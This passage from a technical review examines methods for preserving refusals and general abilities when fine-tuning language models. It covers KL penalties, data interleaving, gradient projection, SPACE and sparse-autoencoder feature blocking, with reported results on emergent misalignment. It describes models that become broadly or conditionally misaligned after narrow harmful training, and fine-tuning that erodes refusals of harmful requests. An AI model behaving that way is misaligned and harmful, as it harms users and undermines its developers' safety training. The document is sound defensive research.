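| Dataset | No defence | KL, λ = 0.03 | KL, λ = 0.1 | 5% harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
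| Code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.5% / 50.2% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 0.6% / 51.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% / 22.7% | 18.4% / 19.6% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 2.3% / 21.2% |
| Medical | 19.8% / 51.7% | 10.3% / 52.5% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 4.4% / 52.0% |
| Security | 26.3% / 16.8% | 13.8% / 15.1% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 1.4% / 17.2% |

Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for their main comparison. This value reduced general misalignment by at least 90% in every case, but the model also learned much less of the trained behaviour. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. On legal advice, its general misalignment fell from 40.8% to 5.8% and its narrow misalignment from 31.3% to 7.7%.

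The weaker penalty (λ = 0.03) allows a fairer comparison. With it, the model learned insecure code almost as well as without a penalty, and general misalignment fell by 87%. For medical advice, misalignment fell by about half, with no loss in the trained behaviour. For legal advice, it fell by only 27%, while the trained behaviour fell by 14%. So the penalty reduced misalignment more than it reduced the trained behaviour, but the difference varied greatly between datasets.

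Even the medical comparison is slightly uneven. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, and their share of the medical answers fell from 32% to 20% with the penalty. The share that were neither misaligned nor incoherent rose from 16% to 28%, which suggests that the penalised model had learned somewhat less. Kaczér and colleagues also don't report earlier checkpoints of the ordinary runs, which would show whether less training could have had the same effect.

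Preliminary results from Soligo and colleagues suggest why a KL penalty on medical questions also reduces misalignment on other questions. Their broadly misaligned model was closer to the original in weights than the narrow model was, but farther from it in KL divergence, even on medical questions. If that holds here, a penalty on distance in weights favours the broad solution, while a KL penalty favours the narrow one.

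Every score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. For the legal dataset at λ = 0.1, the paper gives 2.2% general misalignment in one place and 3.0% in another.

#### The cost to harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues tested how the KL penalty affects useful learning by teaching the model arithmetic with redefined operators. In one version, plus means times, so 4 + 2 = 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three redefined versions. With the penalty, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%. When the operators kept their normal meaning, the model scored 48% with the penalty and 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

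This fits the calculation above, since the original model gives the answer 8 almost no probability. But complete failure is worse than the calculation predicts, so the penalty may also have slowed learning so much that a single pass over the data was not enough.

A more realistic task was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%, the ordinarily fine-tuned model 41.6%, and the penalised model 44.6%. The task may have required less change than it appears to, because the answers are phrases copied from a given passage. The model may have needed to learn a new answer format more than new facts, although Kaczér and colleagues consider Faroese a task that requires substantial new knowledge.

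They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. With KL penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it ended at 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, the last of which is below the starting accuracy.

### A penalty on activations

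Another way to limit change inside the model is to penalise changes in its activations. LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the term

λ‖a_θ(x) − a_θ₀(x)‖²

where a(x) contains the activations for the input x. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to every fifth layer and all token positions, again on the harmful training data.

LDIFS had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. At λ = 1, the strongest setting tested, general misalignment went from 25.3% to 26.8% for legal advice and from 19.8% to 20.2% for medical advice. The trained behaviour also barely changed, and the model learned the redefined operators as well as it did without the penalty. Since the penalty affected neither learning nor side effects, it was probably too weak. The experiment shows that LDIFS failed at these settings, but it doesn't show that distance between activations is the wrong thing to limit.

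### Mixing in harmless data

A developer can also protect old behaviour by training on examples of it. Kaczér and colleagues call this interleaving, and took the extra examples from the benign split of WildGuardMix, which contains answers to harmless requests. Adding 5% of such data left the trained behaviour intact in all four domains (last column of the table). For legal, medical and security advice, it also left less general misalignment than the KL penalty on the training data (λ = 0.03) did at equal task learning.

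Interleaving 20% extra data raised the share of incoherent answers to general questions to between 24% and 33%, compared with 11% to 23% without a defence. The KL penalty at λ = 0.1 lowered it to at most 2.3%. Since incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, the rise in incoherence could account for some of the drop in misaligned answers from interleaving, but only a small part. With 5% extra data in the security run, incoherent answers rose by 7 percentage points while misaligned ones fell by 25.

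Two changes reduced this problem. One was to have the original model write the answers to the extra requests. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 5% of such data left 0.1% to 4.3% of general answers incoherent, compared with 6.4% to 8.3% for the original WildGuardMix answers. The other was to select examples that misaligned models gave a much lower probability than the aligned model did, excluding refusals. With 5% selected data, general misalignment in the smaller model was 0.3% to 1.5% across the four datasets, and the trained behaviour stayed intact. The misaligned models used for the selection were trained on other domains, so the method doesn't require knowing the harmful dataset in advance.

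#### The link between interleaving and KL penalties

Training on the original model's own answers is closely related to a KL penalty. If p is the original model's distribution over answers and q the fine-tuned model's, the average loss on such answers is

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = KL(p‖q) + H(p)

Training can't change H(p), the entropy of the original model, so lowering the loss on that model's answers is, on average, the same as lowering the KL divergence on those requests. A direct penalty is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the sampled one.

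Training on answers written by another model or a person pulls the model towards that source's style from the start, whereas a KL penalty initially has no gradient because the model still matches the original. That pull may explain the loss of coherence.

It also suggests a third option, applying the KL penalty to harmless requests outside the task but not to the training data. The penalty then no longer opposes the task directly, as in the two-weight example. The successful penalty in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* worked this way and left the trained medical behaviour intact. In the same paper, mixing in good advice from other fields did not confine the misalignment to medicine.

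#### Why results on interleaving disagree

That failure is hard to reconcile with the good results of Kaczér and colleagues. A 2026 workshop paper, *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, examined the disagreement on the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that no single property of the extra data explained it. Much of the difference came from the evaluation, because the standard questions are short and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment. The paper also identified a region in the model's activations that predicts whether a set of extra examples will work. Rewriting harmless data to fall within this region greatly reduced misalignment in both models.

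Kaczér and colleagues tested KL penalties on the same short questions, so a low rate of misalignment in those tests may not carry over to longer prompts either.

Prompts that resemble the training data can also reveal misalignment that does not appear in answers to general questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on harmless recipes mixed with fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient. With 10%, 20% or 30% harmful recipes, the models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when the question mentioned fish or the sea, and did so more often as the share of harmful recipes rose.

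*ContextLift* (2026) reports the same problem with interleaved safety data. Ordinary interleaving reduced misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but one sentence hinting at the trained domain raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal advice and 58.2% for medical advice. Using the same safety examples twice did not help. The paper proposes placing the safety examples in contexts taken from the fine-tuning data. With this change, the models still gave bad advice on 93% to 99% of questions in the trained domain, about as often as with ordinary interleaving.

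A KL penalty computed only on inputs far from the task may therefore be too easy to satisfy. It should also cover inputs that look like the training data but call for the old behaviour, because narrow and broad solutions are hardest to tell apart on those inputs.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

KL divergence may also predict side effects when training does not penalise it. Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings. They then compared the best models from each method at the same accuracy on the new task, using six older benchmarks to measure forgetting. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost some of theirs as they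 improved at the new task. This trade-off was no better in supervised models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

The researchers needed hundreds of runs to find the cause, so they switched to a small three-layer image classifier. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

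This task has many perfect solutions at very different distances from the original model. In an invented example, the original gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 for some image, and each odd label 0.02. One solution gives every even label 0.198 and every odd label 0.002. Another gives the label 0 a probability of 0.95, the other even labels 0.01 each and the odd labels 0.002 each. Both are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.14 for the first and 2.01 for the second.

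Shenfeld and colleagues then tested which measure of change best predicted forgetting. They fitted a quadratic curve to each and calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖fine-tuned), new task | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖original), new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
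| Activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Some models forgot little even though their weights moved far, while others forgot a lot after their weights moved only slightly. The list of measures doesn't include the plain Euclidean distance that most distance penalties use, but the related measures all predicted forgetting much worse than KL divergence did.

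The low value for the Fisher-weighted distance is odd, because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task. For small updates, this distance should approximate the change in behaviour on the inputs that matter. The updates were probably too large for the quadratic formula, or the matrix approximation was too coarse.

In a further experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that solve the new task with the least possible KL divergence from the original model, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting classifier forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, which supports a causal role for KL divergence. Forgetting apparently depended on the solution the training led to rather than on the algorithm.

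#### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own answers. If a model generates answers and the wrong ones are discarded, the rest follow its original distribution restricted to correct answers. They prove that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, with the new distribution as the first argument. Under further assumptions, repeated reinforcement learning steps also converge to the closest solution that the model can represent. They acknowledge that neural networks don't strictly meet these assumptions. The proof also doesn't show why a small divergence on the new task should protect old ones.

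Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its score on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the task score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks.

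One of their results doesn't fit the simple version of the explanation. They also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the original model had generated before training. By the proof above, such answers come from the closest possible solution. Yet after training on general-knowledge questions this way, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning. It also lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after reinforcement learning. They had sampled only five answers per question, so the model may have memorised these instead of learning the distribution they came from. Generating new answers before each pass over the data removed most of the forgetting.

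#### The weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. This corresponds to an R² of 0.27 in a linear fit, far below the 0.96 that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Part of the gap comes from the choice of model, since Shenfeld and colleagues' R² for language models was 0.71. The KL estimates in *Retaining by Doing* are also noisy, because each uses only 100 examples.

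Pooling different tasks probably matters most. The paper lists KL divergence and forgetting for its two smallest models. Supervised fine-tuning produced divergences of about 800 to 1,250 on an arithmetic puzzle and 3 to 48 on general-knowledge questions, but forgetting was similar. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between divergence and forgetting is 0.52 across all 18 results, but 0.75 for instruction following alone and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks. These correlations are not in the paper. The per-task correlations are rough because each uses only six results, and they partly reflect the large gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Still, they suggest that KL divergence can rank several ways of learning one task by how much forgetting they cause, but that the same divergence can come with different amounts of forgetting on different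 tasks.

Even within a task, a larger KL divergence doesn't always come with a larger loss. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points at a KL divergence of 3.0 but 11.9 points at 9.2.

### From prediction to penalty

A measure that predicts forgetting isn't necessarily a good penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty on the new task, and the trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that on a series of tasks chosen to be unfamiliar to the model, the penalty failed to prevent forgetting and also made the model learn less. The paper argues that KL divergence on the current task can stand in for forgetting only when the new and old tasks are similar enough.

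The R² of 0.96 from the small classifier may not hold for a large model. In the classifier, KL divergence on digits tracked damage to clothing recognition, but both abilities shared the same small network. A large model may have room to change its behaviour on a new task without disturbing a very different old one. In that case, penalising KL divergence on the new task restricts learning for no benefit.

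Limiting the change in behaviour is most clearly better than limiting the change in weights when the developer can choose inputs outside the task where the old behaviour should remain. The weights can then change a lot, as long as the behaviour on those inputs barely changes. As with importance weights, the developer has to anticipate where side effects might appear. A KL penalty on the training data doesn't require this, but it limits learning most when the task requires the model to behave differently than before.

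## Steering the update away from sensitive directions

Projection removes the part of each training step that would change the protected behaviour, and trains the model with the rest. A KL penalty, by contrast, lets training sacrifice some of that behaviour for a lower task loss.

### How projection works

The developer first chooses inputs on which the model should not change, such as harmful requests that it refuses. Each training step then goes as follows:

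1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on the fine-tuning examples.
2. Compute the gradient u of the protected output, for instance the log probability of a refusal.
3. Subtract from g its component along u.
4. Take the gradient step with what is left.

For one protected direction, the formula is

g′ = g − ( (g · u) / (u · u) ) u

The resulting update is perpendicular to u, so a small step along it leaves the protected output unchanged. If there are several protected directions, the method makes them perpendicular to one another and then subtracts the update's component along each.

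In the two-weight example, fine-tuning pushes the weights along (1, 0) and the protected direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projected step is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which points in the same direction as the zero-spillover update (1, −0.75).

Projecting out the sensitive direction means the update has to be longer to make the same edit. In a linear model, it must be 1/√(1 − c²) times as long, where c is the cosine between the two gradients. That is 1.25 times at c = 0.6 and 7.1 times at c = 0.99. At c = 1 the projection removes the whole step, so the model learns nothing.

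### Origins in continual learning

The idea comes from continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. In 2017, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which keeps some examples of each earlier task. Before each update, GEM checks whether the update would raise the loss on those examples. If so, it uses the nearest update that wouldn't.

Orthogonal gradient descent, which Farajtabar and colleagues proposed in 2019, stores gradients of the model's outputs on old examples and removes all components along them from each new update. It therefore prevents those outputs from changing in either direction, whereas GEM still allows one kind of spillover, improvements that lower the loss on old examples.

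Doan and colleagues connected these methods to the neural tangent kernel in 2021. They showed that forgetting in the lazy regime depends on an overlap matrix, which compares the main gradient directions of the old and new tasks and is closely related to tangent-space overlap. They also proposed storing only the strongest directions. Some reduction in storage like this is essential for a language model, because one gradient for 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a thousand would take 16 terabytes.

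*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, treating safe behaviour as the old task. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) instead protects general abilities during safety training. The null space in its title is the set of directions that don't affect those abilities.

### Whether refusals have directions of their own

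Projection preserves both refusals and the new task only if the two depend on different enough directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They looked for safety directions in the difference between each base model and its released chat version, and in the difference between the base model and a copy they had fine-tuned only on safe answers to risky questions. They took the strongest singular directions of each difference as the candidate safety subspace.

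In the first experiment, they fine-tuned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update. Instead, the two updates had about the same share of their squared length in the subspace, and that share was no larger than in a random subspace of the same size.

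The candidate directions had somewhat more effect per unit of length on both behaviours. Keeping the part of the maths update that lay in the subspace gave better maths scores than keeping an equally large random part, and keeping the corresponding part of the harmful update led to more harmful behaviour than keeping a random part. Some of the differences were small. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-1B was 3.66 with three quarters of the candidate directions and 3.56 with the same number of random ones.

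The second experiment resembles how a developer would use projection. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, and removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the candidate directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. For the same maths accuracy, removing the candidate directions therefore reduced harmfulness less than removing random ones.

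They also compared the main directions of the updates in pairs. If safety training and harmful training moved the model back and forth along the same directions, their updates should overlap more than any other pair. That pair never had the largest overlap and sometimes had the smallest. Harmful and harmless prompts also occupied overlapping regions of the model's activation space.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that methods based on linear subspaces face fundamental limits, but their experiments are stronger evidence against the subspaces they tried than against all subspaces. A weight difference contains everything that changed during safety training, including style and format, while projection as described above uses gradients on the protected inputs. Wei and colleagues did weaken refusals without much loss of accuracy, using weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.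 Excluding weights that mattered for both may have made the separation possible. The experiment with the mixed dataset also trained the model to produce harmful responses, so it is weaker evidence about refusals that weaken as a side effect of training on harmless data.

### Removing part of the update after training

Developers can also project the update once, after fine-tuning. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Bao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPACE, a method that does this without any data. It assumes that a model's existing abilities depend mostly on the strongest directions of its original weight matrices.

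Let W₀ be an original matrix and ΔW the change from fine-tuning. SPACE finds the input directions that W₀ amplifies most, and takes just enough of them to account for half of the sum of its squared singular values. With P₀ for the projection onto these directions, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + ΔW(I − P₀)

where I is the identity matrix. The part of the activations that lies along the strong directions passes through the original matrix, and the rest passes through the fine-tuned one.

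Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 maths problems and compared SPACE with several other ways of editing the fine-tuned weights, including averaging them with the original ones. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 28.8 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 40.3 | 38.1 | 40.9 | 42.0 |
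| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 26.8 | 23.4 | 26.8 | 27.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 42.6 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 44.6 |

SPACE raised the average score by 2.85 points on six maths tests and by 2.26 points on six other tests. The model lost less of its old ability and was better at the new task, so learning less can't explain the improvement.

SPACE never lengthens the update, so it is important to compare it with averaging, which shortens the update equally in all directions. Averaging gained 2.17 points on the six other tests, almost as much as SPACE, but only 0.78 on maths. For this model, choosing the direction mainly helped the trained task. For Qwen3-14B-Base, SPACE gained 2.41 and 1.52 points, while averaging lowered both scores.

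SPACE also worked better than stopping early. The ordinary model's checkpoint after 100 of 390 steps was worse than the final model on both groups of tests, by 1.09 and 0.70 points. Applying SPACE to that checkpoint made it better than the final model, by 1.28 and 2.10 points.

The improvement can be small compared with the damage. Maths training lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's instruction-following score from 81.9 to 29.1, and SPACE brought it back only to 36.8.

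The results also leave the assumption about strong directions in doubt. When Bao and colleagues instead removed the update along the weakest input directions, the model recovered much of its performance outside maths but gained almost nothing in maths. If the old abilities depended mostly on the strong directions, restoring the weak ones should not have helped so much. These tests measure only abilities, so it is unknown whether SPACE preserves refusals or prevents emergent misalignment.

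Bao and colleagues report that removing the component after training worked better than projecting it out during training. This may be because constrained training gives the optimizer time to find other weight changes with the same effect. An experiment on emergent misalignment shows this more directly.

### Blocking features linked to misalignment

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) restricts directions in a model's activations instead of its weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning.

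They selected the features in three stages, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice:

1. They compared the two models on 44 prompts and kept the features whose activity had changed most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and pushed the misaligned copy the opposite way to see whether this repaired it.
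3. They ranked the features that did both by the largest effect they had while at most about 10% of the answers became incoherent.

They kept 20 features from layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. Training then adds a penalty for each feature, here one that was more active in the misaligned copy:

λ max(0, z_new − z_original)²

Here z is the feature's activity, measured on the same text in both the model being trained and the original. The penalty is zero unless the feature becomes more active than it was in the original. For features that were less active in the misaligned copy, the penalty instead applies when they become less active.

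Without the penalty, a model trained on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers 40% of the time on a separate set of general questions. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and the model still gave about as much bad financial advice. The strongest penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after layer 20, which can otherwise adapt to the constraint, misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%, but incoherence stayed near its usual level.

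The features found with financial advice also worked in other domains. Across six domains, misalignment fell by an average of 93% relative to training without the penalty. The trained behaviour fell by 4.14% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. The abstract is a little more favourable, reporting a reduction in misalignment of up to 95% and no loss on the trained task. Blocking random features had little or no effect, so the choice of features matters.

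This is a strong result at nearly equal task learning, because the model had to keep giving the bad advice it was trained to give in one field without giving harmful answers elsewhere. A KL penalty and three methods that changed the training prompts or the activations all had a worse trade-off in the same comparison. However, each domain had only 30 to 100 held-out questions for measuring the trained behaviour.

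#### The return of misalignment

These results come from one pass over 5,900 examples. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

Misalignment probably returned because the earlier layers learned to use other directions in layer 20 that had the same effect. The later layers could instead have learned to work around the constraint, but misalignment also returned with those layers frozen. A change in the features' meaning is also less likely, because the autoencoder still described the activations well.

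Two further experiments support it. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model while the model wrote its answer removed the misalignment, so the signal did pass through that layer. Searching the misaligned model again revealed new features that could control its behaviour. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower throughout a long training run.

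The fixed set of 20 features therefore covered the easiest route to misalignment but not every route. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important for refusals did not preserve refusals.

### How curvature can bend an update

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise the more general objection that an update can start out perpendicular to every sensitive direction and still turn towards them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. They say that methods that avoid these directions only at the start give false reassurance.

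Their argument begins with the random-direction calculation, by which a random update should barely touch a small sensitive subspace. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals anyway, so real updates can't behave like random ones. They name three conditions under which the damage should occur even if the first step is harmless:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all of the effect on the protected behaviour comes from a few directions, and it is large along each of them. Formally, the d largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix F for the protected inputs are at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
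- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in the space of these directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where P is the projection onto that space.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights follow the gradient, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, this means that ‖F^½ P H g‖ is at least some positive number γ.

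#### From t² to t⁴

The fourth-power law follows from these conditions in three steps. Let t be the training time, defined as the learning rate times the number of training steps.

1. For small t, the weights have moved by approximately −t g + (t²/2) H g. The first term is the initial direction and the second is the bend.
2. By the second condition, the first term hardly enters the sensitive space. By the third, the second term does, so the drift in that space, weighted by its sensitivity, is at least about (γ/2)t².
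3. The loss of protected behaviour is about half the square of this drift. It is therefore at least about γ²t⁴/8.

If the first gradient does not point into the sensitive space, doubling the training time t multiplies the drift by 2² = 4 and the safety loss by 2⁴ = 16. If it does, the drift would grow in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time would multiply the loss by only 4.

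A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the training path can bend toward a sensitive direction. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −a − 0.1ab, the protected output is b, and both weights start at 0. Changing b has no effect on the loss while a is 0, so training at first raises only a. Once a is positive, raising b also lowers the loss, so training raises b too.

| Training time | a | b | Safety loss, ½b² |
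|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The loss grows about 16-fold each time the elapsed time doubles. Someone who checked the model at time 1 would see almost no damage and might not expect much more by time 4.

#### How well the evidence supports the law

The law is a lower bound for early training. It assumes plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, whereas developers mostly use Adam. It also assumes that the second-order term outweighs the small initial overlap, which happens only after about t = 2ε/γ if the sensitivity is 1.

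Another weakness of the proof is that it subtracts an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. Unless the error term is much smaller than the proof allows, the bound can be negative, and therefore guarantee nothing, when t is small, which is where the approximation is most accurate.

Springer and colleagues' experiments test the first condition and a score based on it. They don't measure how safety loss grows with training time, so they don't test the law.

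For the first condition, they used 100 safe answers to estimate a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. If each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model, so only the steep decline among those 100 is informative.

The overlap score is ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the compressed weight change after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Some of the results were:

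| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 bad medical answers | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for datasets that made the models more harmful. The main exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected for its harmful effect. The score did not clearly separate this set from the harmless ones.

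The score depends on an update's size as well as its direction. Doubling an update without changing its direction quadruples the score, so a dataset can score higher just because it moves the weights farther. Computing the score also requires the finished weights, so a developer can use it to flag a bad model before testing its answers, but not to identify which dataset to avoid before training.

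The score did not clearly track harm under LoRA, a method many developers use, even though the harmfulness of the LLaMA models ranged from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA's intruder dimensions change which directions are sensitive, or that curvature matters more under LoRA.

The table also contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. LLaMA's harmfulness score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, after LoRA training on either summaries or maths. So fine-tuning does not always cause this damage in practice. The theory allows for this, because a task may not meet the third condition.

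### Recomputing the protected directions

The theorem describes training that starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions and is unconstrained after that. It does not cover training that projects those directions out of every step. In the model with the loss −a − 0.1ab, removing the b component from each step keeps b at 0 however long training lasts, and a still grows.

A fixed projection can also fail because the sensitive directions change as the weights move. Suppose the protected output is b + 0.05a² and the task only requires raising a. At the start, where a = 0, the output is sensitive only to b, so a fixed projection blocks changes to b and allows changes to a. By the time a reaches 2, the protected output has risen by 0.2. The drift again grows as a², and the safety loss grows as a⁴.

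Recomputing the protected direction at each step solves this. Once a is positive, each projected step that raises a also lowers b slightly, which nearly cancels the effect on the output. A small error remains because each step has a finite length. If training raises a to 2 in N equal steps, the output still changes by 0.2/N, or 0.002 for 100 steps. Smaller steps therefore reduce this change while producing the same amount of task learning.

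Springer and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They object to projections "unless [they] are continuously updated", and they call for methods that follow the sensitive directions during training. GEM already does so in a way, because it computes the gradients on its stored examples at the current weights. The objection applies more to orthogonal gradient descent, which keeps gradients from earlier in training. Recomputing them mainly adds a pass over the protected examples at each step.

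Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, in which they added newly found features to the block, also suggests that updating helps. However, they searched for the new features after misalignment had returned and then started training again, so they did not update the block during a run. Adding the features also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. Recomputing keeps the protection accurate for the examples a developer has chosen, but can't extend it to behaviour those examples don't cover.

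### Choosing harmless-looking gradients

A developer could also try to avoid sensitive directions by choosing the data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it that had extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Each model was then fine-tuned on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or by one of two methods meant to find the examples least likely to damage safety. The first method picks examples whose gradients are least similar to those of harmful data. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning.

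| Model | Random examples | First selection method | Second selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the standard model complied with 6.2% of harmful requests and the other two complied with none. Selection usually reduced the damage, but in every case more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded after fine-tuning. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument that a good starting direction isn't enough, but it doesn't prove their mechanism, because the least similar examples in Alpaca may still have had some first-order overlap with refusals.

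#### Sharpness before and after fine-tuning

*When Safety Routing Breaks* agrees with Springer and colleagues that refusals depend on few directions, but disagrees about how sharp the model's safety is before fine-tuning. Extra refusal training lowered the largest Fisher eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, so safety was "not globally sharp" at that stage. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the largest eigenvalue in one matrix of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. The paper concludes that fine-tuning makes the model's last layers sensitive again and disrupts the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

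The rise in the eigenvalues may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The paper estimates the Fisher matrix from the gradients of fixed refusal texts, and a token's gradient shrinks with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The Fisher matrix uses the squared gradient, so a fall in p from 0.99 to 0.5 raises (1 − p)² from 0.0001 to 0.25, or 2,500-fold, even if nothing else about the model changes. Extra refusal training would lower the eigenvalues for the same reason.

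The paper also copied activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one. Copying them at the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But hardly any computation remains after that layer, so copying its activations is almost the same as copying the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that the damage happens there.

#### Restoring refusals afterwards

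Refusals came back easily, which is the better evidence that fine-tuning left much of the refusal mechanism intact. After training on 100 ordinary examples, 10 safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests down to 0%. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 were enough. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered compliance without any training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

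LoRA delayed the damage. With 100 examples, the three Llama models complied with 2.4% to 24.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59.6% to 85.7% after full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA models complied with 31.2% to 58.8%. ASAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, protected the models less than LoRA did. The paper doesn't measure how well each model learned the Alpaca task, so LoRA may have delayed some of the learning too.

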